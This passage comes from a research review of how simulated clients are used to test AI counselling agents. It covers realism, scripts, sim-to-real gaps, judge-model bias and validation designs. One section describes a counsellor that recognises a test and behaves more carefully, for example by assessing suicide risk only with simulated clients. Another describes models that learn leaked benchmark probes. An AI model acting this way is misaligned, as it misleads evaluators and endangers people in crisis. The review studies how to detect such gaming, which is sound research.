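Each of these three projects found its own client the most realistic, but their rankings of the others differ. The state-tracking client came last in *PatientAct*'s comparison, behind Patient-Ψ, but ranked ahead of Patient-Ψ in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Realism ratings evidently depend on the raters, the counsellor and the underlying model, so a developer should not choose a simulator based on a single comparison.

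Oversharing and too little variety in behaviour are still the most common problems, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), a November report on work in progress. Their design uses the language model only to put the patient's behaviour into words. Software withholds each hidden fact until the clinician has earned enough trust and met a specific condition, and a learning algorithm chooses the patient's behaviour from 672 combinations of feeling, attitude, type of reply and intensity.

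Most simulated patients are also too truthful. Real patients may hide symptoms out of shame or exaggerate them to obtain a benefit. In *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients whose honesty depends on the topic. One might discuss sleep frankly but play down drinking. Under pressure, these patients become more evasive and contradictory.

### Which of these faults can a script correct?

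Some of these simulators, including *PatientAct* and the state-tracking client, also give the client model new instructions at every turn, but those instructions depend on the counsellor's replies. None of the studies measured a client whose instructions were fixed before the session. Any claim about how a script would affect each fault is therefore an inference from how scripts work.

| Fault in simulated clients | Probable effect of a script |
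|---|---|
| Moving to solutions within a few turns | Corrects |
| Disclosing painful matters early | Corrects |
| Resembling one another | Leaves |
| Explaining their own psychology fluently | Leaves |
| Reporting too many symptoms, too severely | Leaves |
| Changing the subject abruptly | May add |
| Resisting whatever the counsellor does | May add |

Pace is the easiest to correct, because the script controls when the client may make progress. Li Hua can't resolve her perfectionism at turn 3 if her instructions for turns 11 to 25 are about the locked-away sheet music. But if every client's script has the same phases, they all progress at the same pace. In PSI-Bench, some people moved on early and many were still stuck at turn 16. To reproduce that spread, the developers would need scripts that progress at different speeds, including some in which the client makes no progress.

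A script prevents early disclosure only if the secret is not yet in the client model's prompt. PsychePass repeats a background summary in every prompt, so if the summary mentions the failed piano exam, Li Hua may bring it up at turn 2. Evoke-Sim and *PatientAct* avoid this by keeping such facts out of the prompt until the client may reveal them. A scripted simulator could do the same by adding each fact at its planned turn.

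The clients sound alike for a different reason. One model writes all their messages, and a script changes what they talk about more than how they talk. Li Hua and a boy whose parents are divorcing would have different troubles but might well use similar vocabulary, write sentences of similar length and be equally good at metaphor. A script may reinforce the clients' fluent self-insight, because each message has to express its theme clearly enough to test a competency. It also leaves little room for replies like "ok" and "dunno", which are common in human conversation. The instruction for verbal style could ask for short, fragmentary messages, but this would probably do more to make their length realistic than to reduce the clients' self-insight.

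A scripted client may change the subject abruptly because the plan doesn't depend on how the conversation is going. Suppose a counsellor asks Lena what the house has been like since her grandmother died, but her next instruction is about a maths test. If she answers in half a sentence and moves on to the test, a reader may take this for avoidance, which is common in real clients. But a real client would be more likely to stay with the subject after a good question than after a clumsy one. The scripted Lena moves on in both cases, and any resistance written into her instructions is also unaffected by the counsellor's skill.

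Researchers could test most of this sorting by running the same profiles with and without a script and applying PSI-Bench's measures to both sets of sessions. Those measures would not detect abrupt changes of subject, so raters could read a client's message, the counsellor's reply and the client's next message, and judge whether the last one follows naturally. Including exchanges from human sessions would show how often real clients change the subject as suddenly.

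## Can a score earned with simulated clients be trusted for real ones?

How realistic a simulated client has to be depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If counsellor A beats counsellor B in a scripted test, a developer might infer that:

- A handles a particular probe better than B
- A counsels better overall
- real clients would fare better with A

To support a claim about how an agent handles one probe, a tester needs a remark that a real client might make, experts who agree on what a good reply contains, and enough repetitions to rule out chance. The simulated client can be unrealistic in other ways. Few teenagers would describe their hoarded pills in flawless sentences, but if a simulated one does, the agent should still ask directly about suicide. Offering breathing exercises instead would be a bad reply.

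The comparison becomes unfair when the client's oddities change the right answer or hide a difference between the counsellors. In *The Average Patient*, for example, patients based only on a severity level could not be used to tell a careful interviewer from one that reported every symptom. A client who mentions suicide in clinical language could also hide a difference, since nearly every current model would notice it.

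To show that A counsels better overall, the tester also has to establish that the probes cover what matters in counselling and that the scoring weights each part sensibly. The sessions must call for skills that a scripted client doesn't require, such as drawing out someone who says little. The most convincing evidence would be that the counsellors rank in roughly the same order when the clients are people instead of a model.

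Transcripts alone can't show whether real clients would fare better. That requires a trial that randomly assigns people to A or B and measures their symptoms, daily functioning and any harm some weeks later. For human therapists, rated competence has predicted outcomes in at least one treatment, cognitive therapy for social anxiety. The link may differ for an AI counsellor because its clients know that no person is listening.

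### When people replace simulated users

Two direct comparisons of simulated and human users come from customer service. Both use τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer with a task such as changing a flight or returning an order, and software then checks whether the database is in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, served both these people and 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent.

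The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They volunteered their details at the start, and when something went wrong they tended to try another approach politely instead of complaining. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49 per cent of messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent for people, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent. On a 0 to 100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. In a small trial, a prompt written to correct these differences made some behaviour more lifelike but lowered one simulator's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

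Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale's length. People considered 71 per cent of the conversations that the software marked as failures to be successful, so its verdicts were also a poor guide to their views. A counselling test that counts an outcome, such as a client's commitment to stop smoking, could differ from clients' own views in the same way.

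Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used a different client model for each of two counsellors could mistake a gap this large for a difference in skill.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. On the tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time with Americans. On those it had completed in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because an agent that fails a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better in the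 next five runs, even with the same simulated customer.

The gap between simulated and human success rates also depended on who the customer was. Averaged over the difficulty levels, it was 11.7 percentage points for white American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for the Standard American English group, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, and 18.9 in both India and the African American Vernacular English group.

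Failed conversations also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the first group, but for only about a quarter of the second. A developer relying on the simulation would therefore put too little effort into misunderstandings that start with the user.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, where 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and lessons with an assistant. The people more often worked step by step, whereas the simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

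Simulated clients are probably too cooperative in counselling as well, because simulated patients are. Hoang and colleagues cite this as a reason to check the simulated patient directly and not just the counsellor's scores. The poorer fit for some groups of speakers probably carries over too, because counselling depends more on how people phrase things than a refund request does. Seshadri and colleagues expect style and culture to matter more in longer conversations, though they did not test this.

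The errors are unlikely to be the same size in counselling. Unlike a customer with a definite goal, a client may not know what they want. A script also removes some of the simulators' faults, such as telling the agent everything at the start. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. The people in both customer-service studies were also role-playing from written instructions and had no real flight to change.

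Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents incorrectly, because each measured only one agent's success with real people. If an easy simulated user adds ten points to every agent's score, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right, and a developer choosing between counselling agents mainly needs the ranking.

### Two interviewers with simulated and acted patients

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) compared two agents in interviews with both simulated patients and people. They trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview, in which the clinician takes a history and proposes a diagnosis and a plan. The model practised on "gated" simulated patients, which held back important facts until it had built rapport and asked about them.

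Then 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked with both the trained agent and the original model. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which agent was which, and the trained agent scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

Both agents also interviewed simulated patients in the same scenarios, and the same AI grader scored both sets of interviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained agent led by 0.34 with simulated patients and by 0.21 with psychiatrists. The simulation ranked the agents correctly, overall and in every category of skill, but exaggerated the trained agent's lead by about 60 per cent.

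The agreement was much weaker for individual scenarios. The trained agent's lead with a simulated patient correlated at only 0.14 with its lead with a psychiatrist in the same scenario (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 0.40). Each agent had one conversation with a psychiatrist per scenario, so chance may have weakened the observed correlation. Still, a developer should not use such a simulation to predict which patients an agent will serve well.

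For comparisons between counsellors, this is modest encouragement. With only two agents, the simulation had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck, and the large gap between them made the ranking easier to get right. The trained agent also asked many more questions. It sent a median of 60 messages in its interviews with psychiatrists, where the original model sent 8. With simulated patients, the trained agent sent 16. A distressed person might leave a 60-message interview early, even if a psychiatrist playing a patient may sit through it.

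### When client, judge and counsellor are related

The client, counsellor and judge in a scripted test may all be models from the same family. Habits they share can then be mistaken for good counselling. The client model may respond warmly to phrases it would have generated itself, and the judge model may score them higher for the same reason.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the judge model's part in this. Models from four families compared answers to general questions written by relatives of all four, and none judged its own answers. The difficulty is that a strong family can look biased merely because its answers are good. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the points they could have won and the other families' answers 46.0 per cent on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly.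 Awuni and colleagues therefore calculate

lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j

where P(j, f) is the share of points that judge j gives to answers from family f. The other judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4 per cent, so Qwen's lift is 62.0 − 54.4 = 7.6 points. The judge from the Yi family seemed unbiased, because it gave Yi's answers only 49.7 per cent. The other judges gave them 42.1, however, so Yi's lift is also 7.6 points.

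All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judge models could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the lift by 61 per cent.

These models date from 2024, and other results are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports lifts of 3.8 and 2.6 points for Gemma and Llama judges, but a drop of 2.8 points for a Qwen judge. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judge models favoured their own answers. It also cites earlier work in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own answers on programming but showed the reverse bias on medical questions. A tester therefore has no standard figure for correcting a counselling score.

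A lift of 7 points could easily reverse the order of two neighbours in PsychePass's ranking, but it would not explain the gap between top and bottom. The simplest precaution is to repeat the scoring with judge models from other families. When Schmidgall and colleagues replaced their Gemini grader with GPT-5.6-Luna on a larger set of 127 simulated scenarios, the trained agent's lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.17. Ordinary family bias probably didn't cause the drop, because both agents were Gemini models. Training may have fitted the agent to what a grader like Gemini scores highly, or GPT-5.6-Luna may have used a narrower range of scores.

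Bias from the client model is harder to check, because replacing that model changes the whole conversation. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have to pair clients from each of several model families with counsellors from all of those families, using the same judges throughout. They could then calculate a lift for client models in the same way as for judges.

### A counsellor that recognises the test

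A language model may behave more carefully if it recognises that a conversation is a test. Clinicians do something similar when they exaggerate their empathy with an actor playing a patient. In the worst case, an AI counsellor would assess suicide risk thoroughly with every simulated client and skip the assessment with real ones, so its high crisis score would be dangerously misleading.

Simulated clients often differ from real ones in ways a counsellor could notice. Hoang and colleagues found that simulated patients write much longer messages than people do, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were conspicuously polite. A script may add other clues, since few real clients bring up a bereavement, a hint of self-harm and an invitation to coffee within 44 turns. This evidence from 2026 shows that a counsellor could recognise a simulated client, but not that any counsellor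 does so or behaves differently as a result.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can search it for remarks that the client seems artificial. An experiment is more informative, because a model may detect this without writing it down. The tester could rewrite Lena's messages to be short and untidy, like a real teenager's, and see whether the counsellor handles her remark about her family worse. Untidy messages are also harder to understand, so the tester would then repeat the experiment with the same untidy messages but tell the counsellor that it was being tested. If it handled the crisis better, it was probably taking more care because of the test. If it still handled the crisis poorly, the untidy messages were probably just harder to interpret.

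### Public scripts and training on scripts

Publishing the scripts lets other researchers check a test and reuse it. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, print the instructions for their simulated users, including one who tries to get the chatbot to agree that nothing will ever improve. But published scripts can end up in the data developers use to train new models. An AI counsellor might then give the expected answer to a probe without being any better at detecting danger.

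Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their agent partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, so it was unlikely to have trained on the benchmark's tasks. The agent succeeded more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, but they could not tell whether this was because Claude was more capable or because it had already seen the tasks. Scripts that leak into training data can therefore distort a test through the client model as well as through the counsellor.

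Old public tests may also become too easy. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran four published safety tests on Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash, and on six general-purpose models. On two of the tests, every model scored close to 100 per cent. One cannot tell from the scores whether the models have become safer or their developers trained them on similar prompts.

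Testers can publish a sample of their scripts and keep the rest private. Suppose an AI counsellor passes 92 of 100 public crisis probes but only 75 of 100 private ones of equal difficulty. The 17-point difference has a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 27 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the counsellor has probably learned the public probes.

Training a counsellor on simulated sessions can inflate its score even when the scripts are private. PsychePass's trained counsellor improved with new clients, but those clients followed the same kind of script as the ones in training. Schmidgall and colleagues' agent had a larger lead with the simulated patients it had practised on than with psychiatrists, though the training evidently helped it with people too. A developer who has trained a counsellor on one simulator therefore needs a different simulator, or people, to measure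 the result.

Training on simulated clients can also pass the simulator's faults on to the model. In *The Average Patient*, a screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate than one trained on real respondents with the same total scores.

### Evidence from live sessions

No study seems to have compared the scores several counsellors earned with simulated clients against ratings or outcomes from real clients. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes a long-standing split between research on the quality of replies and research on patients' outcomes.

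Even developers who check their simulations against clinical opinion usually don't test them against real clients. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which presents a safety test with simulated users, itself raises the question of validity. The test's developers asked clinicians whether the simulated users were realistic and had them rate the conversations using the same rubric as the judge model. Both checks are worthwhile, but a chatbot could pass such a test and still do badly with actual users.

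However, several teams have scored live AI sessions on scales made for human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research at Aarhus University in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. The chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The researchers' own abstract, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, reports an overall shortfall of about 0.3 standard deviations but no significant difference from the six best-conducted human studies. The raters knew they were reading an AI's sessions, which may have raised or lowered the scores.

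The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration and worse on techniques such as identifying key beliefs and guiding discovery. The general-purpose models in TherapyGym had a somewhat similar profile with simulated patients. The top model got close to full marks for understanding, but all of them did poorly on agendas and homework. This similarity hints that simulated patients can reveal real strengths and weaknesses, though the models and raters differed.

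Live sessions can also reveal failings that a test has no category for. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* (Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer, 2026), one volunteer discussed a relationship problem with a GPT-based model. Twelve experienced supervisors, who did not know that the therapist was an AI, rated it moderately competent but weak on pacing and cultural context. PsychePass has no competency for either. However, one volunteer's session can't show how common these faults are.

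The largest of these comparisons comes from Limbic, a company that sells AI for mental health care. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, randomly assigned 227 people to a general-purpose model, the same model with Limbic's software guiding the therapy, or a licensed CBT therapist. Clinicians rated the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The guided models scored 43 per cent higher than the plain ones and beat the therapists. However, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, there were only six therapists and they worked entirely by text. Working by text probably put them at a disadvantage.

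Limbic also looked at outcomes among 8,920 users of its app. Of those with the most exposure to the guiding software, 52 per cent recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those with less. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups. The software is most active during structured therapeutic sessions, so the users with the most exposure had probably done the most therapeutic work and might have recovered more often anyway.

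*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomised trial of Limbic's app. People engaged more with the app than with digital workbooks, but their clinical outcomes over six weeks were no better. The trial may have used an earlier version of the software, so it does not contradict the high competence ratings, but it is still a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of benefit.

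Trials that measure symptoms are rare. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review, found that only 4 of 55 studies assessed effects on treatment and that 2 of those included diagnosed patients. A later review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, counted ten studies of treatment support, four of them prospective. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a marked reduction in symptoms among people who used the chatbot Therabot for eight weeks. Claims about clients' welfare need this kind of evidence, but a trial of one chatbot cannot show whether a simulated test ranks chatbots correctly.

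Records of real conversations can at least show how an AI counsellor handles crises with real clients. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, randomly sampled 600 of 20,000 conversations with Ash. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With so few cases, the true rate at which Ash gives crisis resources in such conversations could be as low as 54 per cent. In a wider search, the clinicians confirmed 80 risky conversations that a separate safety filter had missed, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

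One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the filter missed later messages that contained only the code. Someone writing a script for a simulated client would be unlikely to think of such a code. But Ash was the only chatbot in the audit, so the audit provides no ranking to compare with one from simulated clients.

### A study that would settle the matter

A validation study could test the same counsellors with scripted client models, human actors working from the same profiles, and consenting people who want help. The researchers would rank the counsellors separately for each group of clients. Before the first session, they would publish how closely the rankings must agree for the scripted test to pass.

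Spearman's rank correlation is a suitable measure:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of counsellors and d is the difference between a counsellor's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With eight counsellors, ρ is still 0.95 if two pairs of neighbours swap places. If the counsellor that came first with scripted clients comes last with real ones, and the others move up a place, ρ falls to 0.33.

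Eight counsellors are too few, though. A ρ of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.96, so the test could be nearly useless or excellent. With 20 counsellors, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. The researchers could require the whole interval to lie above 0.5, which with that many counsellors would take a ρ of about 0.77. They should also report the agreement within the top ten, because a few very weak counsellors can make two rankings look alike.

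With 40 real clients per counsellor, the study would need 800 people, each assigned at random and seen once. Clinicians would rate all the transcripts on one scale without knowing which counsellor or kind of client was involved, and the judge model would rate them too. If the clinicians' rankings agreed between scripted and real clients but the judge model's did not, the error would come from the judge model. If the ranking with scripted clients matched the ranking with actors but not the ranking with real clients, the actors were probably imperfect stand-ins too.

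Ratings of real sessions are noisy, so even an excellent scripted test would not reach a ρ of 1. The researchers could estimate how much agreement is possible by splitting the real clients into two random halves and comparing the rankings from each. Zhou and colleagues set a similar benchmark by comparing separate groups of human customers.

This design can't validate the crisis probes with real clients. The Aarhus researchers excluded students with severe distress, and any responsible study would do the same and have a clinician follow each session. Evidence on crises would have to come from actors and from audits of real conversations, such as the Ash audit.

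To find out whether clients fare better, the researchers would need a longer trial with fewer counsellors. They could choose two with very different scores in the scripted test, assign people to one or the other for several weeks, and compare their symptoms afterwards. Reliably detecting a small but worthwhile difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per counsellor. Both counsellors would have to be safe enough to offer to people in distress, which rules out the worst performers and makes a large difference in outcomes less likely.
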